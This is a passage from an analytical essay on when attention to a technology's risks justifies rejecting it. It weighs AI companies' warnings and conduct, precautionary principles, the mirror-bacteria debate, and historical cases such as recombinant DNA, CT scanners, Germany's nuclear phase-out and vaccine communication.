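A company might gain from warning about its own technology, so conduct is better evidence of belief than words, especially when someone who didn't believe the warnings would lose by it. Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have received his shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He still owns shares in OpenAI, and a famous resignation can bring its own rewards. Even so, giving up a stake in Anthropic while it was preparing to go public is hard to explain as a marketing stunt. His resignation is good evidence that he was frightened, but not good evidence that his fears were justified.

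He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, and that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. Someone who wanted only to damage the company would probably have left that out, which makes the rest of his account a little easier to believe.

For a company, some kinds of conduct are much more telling than others:

| What the company does | Would it do this if it didn't believe its warnings? |
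|---|---|
| Publishes essays about the danger | Quite possibly, since they cost little and attract attention |
| Calls for limits on every company | Possibly, if it is ahead and the limits would keep it there |
| Invites evaluators whom it can dismiss | Possibly, for the good publicity |
| Supports a regulator that could block its own products | Probably not, unless it expected to control the regulator |
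| Holds back a profitable model while its rivals release theirs | Very unlikely, unless the model had other problems |

Anthropic's immediate commitment to embedded evaluators belongs in the third row unless Anthropic gives the evaluators powers that it can't take back. The companies could reply that the last row is unfair, because holding back alone would let someone less careful take the lead. This is the argument about competitors again, and it may be correct, but the companies could still say in advance which findings would make them delay a release, or which model they would postpone if the others agreed to do the same. In mid-September, when several chief executives were calling for a slower pace, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that none of them had named a model they would release later as a result.

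## When does studying a risk rightly end in rejecting the technology?

AI companies that warn about their own products have kept building them. But researchers who study a danger sometimes conclude that nobody should build the technology, and they can be right. In December 2024, a group of scientists advised against making a kind of bacterium that several of them had spent years working towards. They needed other premises besides the risk, because a risk alone can't justify rejecting a technology.

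### Jonas's rule

The philosopher Hans Jonas set a low bar for rejecting a technology. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), he argued that when everything is at stake, people should give a bad forecast more weight than a good one. The Claremont Review of Books quotes his rule that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never be a stake in a gamble. If a technology had an 80% chance of a wonderful outcome and a 20% chance of ending humanity, someone comparing expected values might accept it if the good outcome was good enough, but Jonas would reject it regardless.

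He had several reasons:

- Big changes are more likely to go wrong than right. Evolution proceeds in small steps, so most of its failures are small, but technology changes a lot at once and leaves little time for corrections.
- Technologies gather momentum. People are free to decide whether to start, but stopping is hard once jobs, money and habits depend on the result.
- People already have a great deal to lose. Human beings can understand the world and act morally, and Jonas thought no improvement was worth risking that.
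- Anyone who gambles also puts other people's interests at stake. That is unavoidable in ordinary life, but nobody has the right to stake everything that everyone has.

As an exception, Jonas allowed a leader to risk everything to avert a terrible fate, but never to reach a wonderful one, because people can do without the greatest good but cannot live with the greatest evil.

The point about momentum has held up well, since AI companies now say that none of them can safely slow down alone. The point about evolution is weaker, because most species that ever lived are extinct even though they evolved in small steps.

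A bigger problem is deciding which bad forecasts count. Jonas didn't require them to be probable, and almost any choice could conceivably end in disaster. A country that gave up vaccine research because it feared a laboratory leak might later meet a plague it couldn't stop. If the possibility of catastrophe were enough to rule out a choice, the country could neither do the research nor give it up.

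### Weak and strong precaution

The same difficulty affects the precautionary principle, a family of rules for taking protective action before anyone has proved harm. Governments adopted a weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Scientists, lawyers and campaigners who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 proposed a stronger version. They wanted precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. On the strictest reading, nobody may proceed until they have shown that the activity is safe.

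Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new pesticide kills bees. Under the weak principle, a government could restrict the pesticide without waiting for proof of harm, as long as the restriction would do more good than harm. The government would have to keep the pesticide off the market until its maker proved it safe under the strictest strong principle, no matter how much of their harvest farmers lost in the meantime.

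The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle forbids every option, because doing nothing has risks too. A country that bans nuclear reactors for fear of accidents will probably burn more coal and gas, which also threaten health and the environment. The principle therefore forbids the reactors, the coal and gas, and even going without electricity, since hospitals need it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks, often those of whatever is new.

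Sunstein accepts the weak precautionary principle, which says only that scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction. Defenders of the strong principle usually reply by restricting it to catastrophic or irreversible harms, and Sunstein himself accepts a narrow rule against catastrophe. United Nations University reports that the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board likewise recommends precaution about deep-sea mining because the uncertainty is high and the damage could be irreversible.

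The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more exact restriction in 2006, borrowing from John Rawls. Under it, people should choose the option with the least bad worst case if nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, people care little about gaining more than that option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes.

Restricting the precautionary principle to catastrophic risks answers Sunstein's objection only if one option risks catastrophe and the other doesn't. If building a technology and not building it could both end humanity, we can't use even the restricted principle to choose between them.

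### Is any risk of extinction acceptable?

Some people would set a numerical limit on risk. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that AI's benefits could not justify more than a negligible risk of extinction. They aren't against AI and want people to enjoy its benefits, but they think developers should go slowly and carefully enough to make the risk negligible.

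The limit is easy to test against a baseline that carries a risk of its own. Take "negligible" to mean 0.001% a century, and suppose that:

1. Without a certain technology, humanity has a 1% chance of extinction this century.
2. The technology would cut that chance to 0.2%.
3. Launching it carries a one-off 0.1% chance of causing extinction.

With the technology, the total risk is 1 − 0.999 × 0.998, or about 0.3%. But the technology's own risk is a hundred times the limit, so anyone who applied the limit to that risk would reject the technology and leave humanity with more than three times the chance of extinction. If the limit applied to the total risk instead, it would rule out both options, since 0.3% with the technology and 1% without it are both far above the limit. Sunstein's objection would then apply again.

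Studying the risks of asteroid deflection could rightly end in rejecting it. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a system for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it. Whether to build such a system depends on which is the greater danger, a natural impact or one caused by the system.

A better rule would limit how much a technology *adds* to the total risk. Let b be the risk of extinction without the technology, b′ the remaining risk with it, and t the risk of the launch itself. The rule then permits a launch only if

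t + (1 − t) · b′ − b

is negligible or below zero. This keeps what is most appealing in Jonas, including his exception for averting something worse. It is still very strict. An AI system with a 10% chance of causing extinction would pass only if it removed roughly ten percentage points of other extinction risk. Curing every disease wouldn't count, and nor would the deaths from ageing that Bostrom includes in his baseline, since neither would end humanity.

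Any fixed limit also gives odd results for risks close to it. A technology with a 0.0009% risk would be allowed even if it only made phones slightly better, while one with a 0.0011% risk would be banned even if it could cure cancer. And nobody knows how to measure AI's risk to a thousandth of a percentage point, so the rule would in effect ban any AI that could plausibly cause extinction until researchers understood it much better.

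### The scientists who changed their minds

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed parts and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. None exists yet, but in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2026) estimate that scientists might be able to make one in ten to 30 years.

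In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria were a favourite, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). They might reveal something about the origin of life and produce new drugs. The foundation later awarded two grants worth nearly $4 million towards designing, building and "safely" deploying mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who was at the meeting, recalls that no immunologist attended.

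Chemists pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life, but hardly anyone followed this up before the MIT researcher Kevin Esvelt began to in 2019. By 2022 he was worried enough to approach David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none could reassure him. A growing group then asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Glass told Ornes that he felt increasingly ill as they worked through the arguments.

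Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) published their conclusion in *Science* in December 2024 as *Confronting risks of mirror life*, which had 38 authors and was accompanied by a 299-page technical report. They wrote that most of them had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks. Kate Adamala, the first author, had shared one of the 2019 grants. She and others had more to gain professionally from a reassuring answer, so it is hard to dismiss them as people who disliked the technology and went looking for reasons to reject it.

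Their argument, in general terms, was:

1. Immune systems largely recognise invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or fight a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep normal bacteria in check might fail too. A mirror bacterium could then spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including people.
2. Laboratories have accidents. Even if scientists designed a mirror bacterium that could live only in a laboratory, others could use what they had learned to make one without that limit.
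3. Drugs and other countermeasures might protect some people or crops, but nobody could deploy them across the whole natural world.
4. The benefits are small, because scientists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways.
5. So nobody should make mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" said that the worst case couldn't be ruled out, but didn't predict it. The paper asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and asked funders not to pay for it. But it recommended no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules and supported continuing research on synthetic cells, so it rejected only one product of the field.

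### The debate in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it wouldn't pose severe risks. Two of the *Science* authors wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of making it.

The best-known reply came that September from Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China builds mirror molecules. Zhu (2025) agreed that a ban on organisms that could endanger health or the environment should be uncontroversial. But he thought it premature to halt basic research over something so distant, and compared a halt to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. His group took nearly four years to make one large piece of a mirror protein, and a living cell needs hundreds or thousands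 of different components.

Zhu's comparison leaves out the other side's worry that nobody could stop a mirror bacterium once it had spread around the world. A faulty power line kills people nearby, and an engineer can switch it off. Zhu makes a stronger case when he questions the biology. Some of the sugars on cell surfaces already occur in both mirror forms, so immune systems might react more strongly to a whole mirror bacterium than to its separate molecules.

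Other scientists doubt the danger of mirror life or its urgency. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas told Ornes that it is "about position 382 on my list" of possible harms to the human race. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes an expert who doesn't take the threat seriously at all because nobody has come close to making mirror life. That is a reason not to panic, but it is a poor reason to oppose a ban, because we lose very little by giving up something nobody is close to making.

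Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, wants to test whether immune systems would detect mirror bacteria. He says this shouldn't be hard, and his centre has proposed experiments that wouldn't bring anyone closer to making such bacteria. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that computer simulations already suggest few existing antibiotics would work against them. The evidence on immunity is less certain, so the experiments could be very useful. A reassuring result might reopen the question of whether to reject the technology.

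The dispute is now mostly about how far a ban should reach. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that makes proteins, could make drugs more efficiently, but it would also be a big step towards a mirror organism.

| | Mirror molecules | A mirror ribosome | A mirror organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kate Adamala | Continue | Draw the line here | Don't make one |
| Paul-Enguerrand Fady | Opinion differs on what is acceptable | Preferably not, and never inside a cell | Don't make one |
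| Ting Zhu | Continue | Worth developing | Prevent any that could do harm |

The UN Secretary-General's board also distinguishes mirror molecules from mirror organisms. United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology* describes the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high".

UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have said they won't fund research that leads to them. But Britain's main public funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. In February 2026, Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies still hadn't imposed a moratorium. Ireland (2026) reported in July, in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, that no research group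 was known to be trying to make mirror organisms.

Zhu and the RAND researchers disagree about when to act. Zhu wants rules that change as knowledge grows, with a checkpoint when someone first assembles a normal self-replicating cell from biological parts. He believes there would still be time after that to stop anyone from making a harmful mirror version. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND's Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) answer that there are few reliable warning signs, and that containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment.

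Events may already have tested Zhu's proposal. *Scientists Build Fully Synthetic Life Form That Can Eat and Reproduce* (Tangermann, 2026) covered a claim on July 1 that scientists had built a synthetic cell that feeds, grows and replicates. Three weeks later, Ireland's article still described the effort to build a normal cell from scratch as unfinished. Whether or not that cell meets Zhu's definition, a checkpoint is useful only if people agree beforehand what counts as reaching it and who has to act when it is reached. Better detection would also help, and *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports a possible way to spot mirror life, but detecting an organism after it has spread is no substitute for not making it.

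### Bill Joy and whole fields of research

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment" in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in Wired in April 2000. He meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics posed dangers that nuclear weapons did not. The products of these technologies might copy themselves, and small groups could use the technologies without rare materials or large factories.

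Joy had spent his career building technology, and his worry about things that copy themselves is similar to the worry about mirror bacteria. But he mostly didn't specify which research should stop, and the fields he worried about have no substitutes. In late 2023, for instance, regulators in Britain and the United States approved the first treatment based on CRISPR gene editing, for sickle cell disease. A strict ban on genetic engineering would have prevented this treatment, and patients couldn't have got it another way.

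A ban on whole fields would also be hard to enforce. Joy feared that small groups could do dangerous work without special materials or buildings. If they can, inspectors have little to look for. Joy cited the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as precedents, but the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite the international ban.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that people should give up specific dangerous technologies, such as tiny machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, but keep the fields that might produce them. The mirror-life scientists took a similar approach. At a 2026 meeting, the science adviser Gérard Escher also preferred clear, narrow red lines to broad rules that try to anticipate every danger, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

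### What justifies a rejection?

The difference between Joy's proposal and the advice on mirror bacteria shows up in a simple calculation. Let G be what a technology is worth if it goes well, L the loss if it goes badly, and a the value of the best alternative. Building has the higher expected value only if the chance of disaster is below

(G − a) / (G + L)

In the earlier example, with a gain of 100, a loss of 300 and no alternative, the cut-off was 25%. Other numbers change it a great deal:

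| Case | Loss if it goes badly | Value of the best alternative | Highest chance of disaster worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 300 | 0 | 25% |
| People can stop the harm early | 10 | 0 | 91% |
| The harm is a hundred times worse | 30,000 | 0 | 0.33% |
| Another route gives most of the benefit | 300 | 95 | 1.25% |
| Far worse harm, and another route | 30,000 | 95 | 0.017%, or about 1 in 6,000 |

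**Grave and irreversible harm** lowers the cut-off because it makes L large. In the second row, the harm would be 10 units a year for 30 years, but people notice it and stop after the first year. Being able to stop makes an otherwise dangerous technology worth trying. People could not stop a bacterium that had spread through the world's soil and oceans.

**The lack of adequate mitigation** matters because a good enough fix could make the technology acceptable even in the worst case. If a fix prevented 99% of the loss in the last row, the cut-off would rise from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 80. The case against mirror bacteria therefore depends heavily on the claim that countermeasures couldn't protect whole ecosystems.

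**Other routes to the benefits** can greatly reduce how much risk is acceptable. The danger is the same in the first and fourth rows, but the highest acceptable risk falls from 25% to 1.25% because people can get 95 of the 100 units without the technology. Joy's fields and mirror bacteria differ most in this respect. It also explains why someone can reject mirror bacteria without a reliable estimate of the risk. Nobody can say whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 50%, but both are far too high if the benefit is a slightly cheaper way of making certain drugs.

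**A ban that can hold** is a condition on the policy and not on the technology. Rejecting something achieves little if somebody else makes it anyway. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out in connection with dangerous uses of AI, the research group that is least worried about the risk may decide the outcome for everyone. If 20 laboratories could build something and each has a 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is

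1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A ban would reduce the total to about 10% if it cut each laboratory's chance to 0.5%, but the total might barely fall if only the careful laboratories obeyed.

Mirror bacteria are a good candidate for a ban. They are difficult and expensive to make, no company depends on them, and they would endanger the people who made them. Kalra and colleagues still expect that some people might try, perhaps because they reject the warnings or think they could control mirror bacteria as a weapon. They want the United States to work openly with China, and to promise not to make mirror life even if it suspects that others are doing so. Owning mirror bacteria would not protect a country against anyone else's, so this promise would not carry the risk it would in most arms races, where a country may need the weapon to deter its rivals. The argument AI companies use, that a careful developer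 should build the technology first, fails here because a second mirror bacterium would only add to the danger.

Rejecting a technology can be right even if it doesn't meet all four conditions. If the harm were bad enough and nothing could reduce it, rejection could be right even if there were no other way to get the benefits. A weak ban may also be better than none if it gives people more time to prepare. But when one condition isn't met, the case for the others has to be stronger. Advanced AI could do grave and irreversible harm, but its benefits are much harder to get in other ways, people disagree about whether safety work will succeed, and many companies and governments want to build it. A ban on superintelligence could still be right, but its supporters have to answer several questions that opponents of mirror bacteria can mostly skip.

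### "Never" or "not yet"?

People who support banning a technology may mean "never", because no discovery could remove their objection, or "not yet", because they would change their minds if a particular problem were solved. The two positions can look identical for decades because both lead to a ban today.

In 2015, UNESCO's bioethics committee said gene therapy could be "a watershed in the history of medicine", but it opposed genetic changes that people would pass on to their descendants (UN News, 2015). It wanted a moratorium on these changes at least until somebody showed that they were safe and effective. It also thought they would threaten the equal dignity of all human beings and revive eugenics, which would be a reason to reject them even if they were perfectly safe.

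The advice on mirror bacteria is formally a "not yet", though it sounds like "never". The scientists said that compelling evidence that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous would change their minds, and they invited others to supply that evidence. Esvelt comes closer to "never", since he wants the work paused, perhaps indefinitely. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed open-ended ban on superintelligence is probably a "not yet".

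Saying "not yet" honestly means naming a condition that can be met and deciding who will judge whether it has been. Otherwise the ban may become permanent without anyone choosing that, or it may collapse when people lose patience. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe made this complaint about colleagues who think it is too early for rules on mirror life. She wanted to know which signs would show that it was no longer too early, and who was responsible for watching for them.

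If a technology's risks might be solved, researchers should work on solving them. If they can't be, the remaining work is to prevent the technology, detect it and prepare for somebody making it anyway. Adamala and colleagues suggested research that would help in either case, such as testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, and none of it requires building a mirror bacterium.

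## Has attention to risk helped technologies or held them back?

The scientists who advised against making mirror bacteria wanted the rest of synthetic biology to continue. Jensen Huang, by contrast, expects warnings about AI to backfire by scaring away the investment that would make it safer. His complaint is a causal version of the inference, in which attention to a technology's risks makes the technology worse. We can test it by looking at what happened to technologies after people drew attention to their risks.

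### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to do this with DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals, until colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and putting DNA from tumour viruses into them. Nobody had fallen ill, and the scientists didn't know how great the danger was.

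About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. The safest work needed little more than good laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab. A few experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for the research it funded. It began relaxing them within three years as the work proved safer than people had feared.

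The research grew quickly under these rules. The biotechnology company Genentech started two months before the rules came out, and by 1978 its scientists and their collaborators had made human insulin in bacteria. Patients in the United States could get it from 1982. The rules did affect which team made it first. Genentech's team built the insulin gene chemically, which the rules barely restricted, while a rival team from Harvard used natural human DNA and had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England.

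So a public warning and a pause didn't end genetic engineering. It is harder to show that they helped it, because we can't know how the field would have developed without Asilomar. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter and thought the alarm had been a mistake. The most plausible benefit was political. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. A panel of local residents who weren't biologists studied the question for several months and recommended allowing the work under the federal rules, with a few additions. Without those rules, the panel might have found it harder to recommend this.

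### CT scanners

A CT scanner combines X-rays from many angles into a detailed picture of the inside of the body. A chest CT scan delivers about 350 times as much radiation as an ordinary chest X-ray. In October 2009, US regulators revealed that a Los Angeles hospital had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose because staff had set up a scanner wrongly. The New York Times published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years. In a 2002 survey, 3% of patients believed that CT scans could raise their risk of cancer, and in a 2010 survey 25% did.

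Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, used this scare to find out what publicity about a danger does to innovation. They compared patents for controlling or reducing radiation with patents for other features of the same kinds of machine, before and after 2010. If the gap between the two groups had stayed the same, each category of safety patent would have had about 1.6 applications a year. It had about 3.4. They made similar comparisons for new products, hospital equipment and the number of scans:

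| What changed after 2010 | Compared with | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Patents for controlling or reducing radiation | Other patents for radiation scanners | About 110% more |
| New radiation scanners submitted to the US regulator | Other medical devices | About 30% more |
| Replacements and major upgrades of CT scanners | Chest X-ray machines | About 25% more |
| High-radiation scans of older Americans | Scans with little or no radiation | About 20% fewer |

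The 110% estimate is probably too high. Companies may have moved researchers from other features to safety, which would widen the gap without adding research. When Galasso and Luo used more distant comparison groups, such as patents for artificial joints, the increase was between 36% and 87%. The estimate for new products is less certain and just short of statistical significance. But almost all the extra products were ones whose makers mentioned radiation dose in their applications, as one would expect if the scare caused the increase.

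Some of the improvements were simple, such as an alert when a dose is too high. Others came from a different method of turning X-ray data into images. Engineers had known about this method since the 1970s but had put it aside because it took 45 minutes to produce one slice of an image, while the usual method took 30 seconds. It could cut the dose by up to 90%, and computers had since become much faster, so manufacturers invested heavily in it. The new images looked artificially smooth at first, and by one estimate radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to them.

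Galasso and Luo didn't measure whether patients ended up healthier. Doctors ordered fewer high-radiation scans, which is good if the missing scans were unnecessary but bad if some of them would have found a tumour. The accidents were also unusually well suited to a calm response. The regulator found that the scanners worked properly when people used them as instructed, so manufacturers could sell safer machines without having to defend the old ones.

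In Galasso and Luo's model, greater fear makes safe products more profitable and risky ones less so, and total innovation rises only if engineers still have plenty of room to make products safer. In an earlier study, they found that when American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants suddenly faced a greater risk of lawsuits, the companies restricted their supplies, and innovation in implants fell sharply.

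### Germany's reactors

Nuclear power is the critics' best example of fear doing harm. Germany had 17 reactors, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity, when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011. About 250,000 Germans protested in the following weeks. The government had recently agreed to let the newest reactors run into the 2030s, but it now permanently shut down eight older ones and returned to an earlier plan to close the rest by 2022. The last reactors shut down in 2023.

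Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a computer model on hourly data to predict how much electricity each power plant would produce, given demand, fuel prices and the supply of wind and solar power. They then ran the model with and without the closures. On average, from 2011 to 2017, the closures had these effects each year:

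- Nuclear plants produced 53 terawatt-hours less, a fall of 38%.
- Plants burning hard coal produced 28.5 terawatt-hours more, gas plants produced 8.3 more, and net imports rose by 10.2.
- Carbon dioxide emissions rose by 36 million tonnes, or 13%.
- Air pollution killed more than 1,100 additional people.

Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at $12 billion a year, most of it from the deaths, which they valued at $7.9 million each. As a check, they used data from pollution monitors near the plants to estimate the deaths again, counting only people who lived within 20 kilometres. This put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion a year instead of $8.7 billion, which implies about 540 deaths instead of 1,100. In the published version, they lowered their estimate of the total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

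Other estimates vary even more. The preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* gives 5,800 avoidable deaths, while *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by the campaign group WePlanet, gives 24,000. In all the estimates, the closures killed people because coal plants ran more. Reactor closures may also have caused deaths in Japan. Jarvis and colleagues cite research which found that electricity became more expensive there after the closures, so people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather.

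Closing reactors also prevents accidents, so was it worth it? Suppose a severe accident in Germany would cost €500 billion. (One estimate for Fukushima is $330 billion to $750 billion.) Closing ten reactors at a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year would break even if together they had a yearly chance of such an accident of between

3 / 500 = 0.6% and 8 / 500 = 1.6%

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, cite a yearly chance of core damage of about 1 in 20,000 for older American reactors. For ten reactors that is 0.05%, so the danger would have to be at least 12 times greater for the closures to be worthwhile. This calculation leaves out the cost of storing nuclear waste, but not every damaged core causes a disaster on the scale of Fukushima, which makes the closures even harder to justify. Jarvis and colleagues also conclude that policymakers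 would have had to greatly overestimate the danger to think the closures worthwhile.

The harm came from Germany closing reactors while its coal plants were still running. If it had closed the coal plants first, the same worry about reactors would have led to far fewer deaths.

### New reactors after Chernobyl

Makarin, Qian and Wang made a much bolder estimate of what the world lost after the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986. Their paper is preliminary, and the calculation has three steps:

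1. They looked at the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. After Chernobyl, the average country's fleet grew by 0.301 fewer reactors a year. Over 38 years, that makes 0.301 × 34 × 38, or about 389 missing reactors.
2. Using satellite data, they found that the air in the nearest city became cleaner when a nuclear plant opened. They calculated that each extra plant would save about 816,000 years of life.
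3. Multiplying the two gives about 318 million lost years of life.

Makarin and colleagues warn readers not to take this figure literally, with good reason. The first step counts reactors, but the second measures the effect of a whole plant, which may have several. If the average plant had two reactors, the loss would be half as large. The satellite data also start in 2001, long after most of the missing reactors would have begun to replace coal. But some versions of the first step give a drop twice as large.

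A bigger problem is the timing. Growth in the number of working reactors slowed immediately after Chernobyl, but American regulators take six or seven years to approve a plant, and building it takes years more. Earlier decisions must therefore have prevented most of the reactors that failed to open in 1987. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, blame the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. They compared the United States with a weighted mixture of other countries and concluded that it could have had about 200 more reactors today. Makarin and colleagues attribute 173 missing American reactors to Chernobyl. These must be mostly the same reactors, so adding the two estimates would count many of them twice.

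Perhaps neither accident deserves all the blame. Poberejsky and Gex acknowledge that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before Three Mile Island, when costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than planners had expected. But they add that only three reactors had been cancelled during construction before the accident, compared with 32 between 1980 and 1984. Researchers at Lund University's IIIEE found that by the 1990s no large, rich countries with fast-growing electricity demand were left that might want a first reactor. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) likewise treats Chernobyl as one factor among several.

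The evidence about how people used the Chernobyl accident is more convincing. In Britain, coal competed with nuclear power, and miners' unions sponsored some members of Parliament. After the accident, these members each gave about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month than other members, when the average for all members was 0.02. They didn't start talking more about hospitals or health, so a general concern for safety probably wasn't the reason. In the United States, donations from fossil fuel companies were associated with more anti-nuclear votes in Congress after the accident but not before. Newspapers that carried twice as much fossil fuel advertising as others increased their anti-nuclear coverage by over 20% more.

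Fear of nuclear accidents helped to keep the more dangerous reactors in use. When electricity companies in democracies didn't build new reactors, they kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and Makarin and colleagues found that old reactors have more accidents. Building fewer reactors therefore did not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

### The deaths that people don't notice

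Critics conclude from the history of nuclear power that people notice the harm a technology does but not the harm it would have prevented. The economist Alex Tabarrok presented Makarin and colleagues' work in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024). Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* claims that the extra air pollution killed far more people than the meltdown.

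In *Out of phase* (2022), Deschenes, one of the economists who studied the German closures, explains why voters might overlook such deaths. A nuclear accident is visible and easy to remember, especially for Germans who lived through the fear after Chernobyl, but nobody can trace a particular death from lung disease to a particular coal plant. In 2015, 81% of Germans supported closing the reactors. Many environmentalists made a similar mistake in the 1970s, worrying much less about coal than about nuclear power. Some even preferred coal as a "bridge fuel", according to *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020).

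The critics are right that this happens, and the affect heuristic would make it worse, since people who dislike reactors tend to underestimate their benefits. But we know about the deaths from coal only because researchers studied the risks of air pollution. The mistake in Germany was to pay a lot of attention to the risks of reactors and very little to air pollution, which was killing more people. Jarvis and colleagues want politicians and the public to learn more about how polluted air affects people's health, and they don't suggest that Germans should stop thinking about danger.

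Prevented disasters are also easy to overlook. If an inspector's report leads a hospital to fix a scanner, the patients who avoid an overdose will never know it. A fair count of unnoticed effects would include both the lives a delayed technology could have saved and the lives warnings did save.

### Should people keep quiet about drawbacks?

If talking about risks makes people reject something useful, officials may be tempted to say as little as possible. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested whether it has this effect. In experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, they gave people descriptions of a vaccine that were open about its good features, open about its bad features, or vague but reassuring.

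People who read an open description of the vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it, as the causal version of the inference predicts, but they trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to be vaccinated. It also lowered their trust and made them more likely to believe conspiracy theories. Officials may therefore gain nothing by hiding a vaccine's drawbacks.

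How much the extra trust is worth depends on what happens later. If candour lowered acceptance by five percentage points now, and the trust it created raised acceptance by one point in each later vaccination campaign, it would take five more campaigns to make up the loss. During a pandemic, that might be too slow. But if people find out about the drawbacks anyway, the officials who kept quiet will probably lose both acceptance and trust. The experiments measured immediate reactions to a description, so they can't show how these effects add up over years.

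Surveys from the pandemic provide weaker evidence for this. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines said that what scientists and politicians told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand, and 61% felt that important information was missing. People aren't always good judges of what changed their minds, and the survey didn't include anyone who was happy to be vaccinated.

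In early 2021, 17 European countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of suspected side effects. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* used a survey of more than 35,000 people in 28 countries, taken around that time, and found that the controversy added relatively little to vaccine hesitancy, which was already growing.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, experts warned that this could disrupt banks, power stations and hospitals. The consultancy Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people concluded that the year-2000 bug had been a false alarm.

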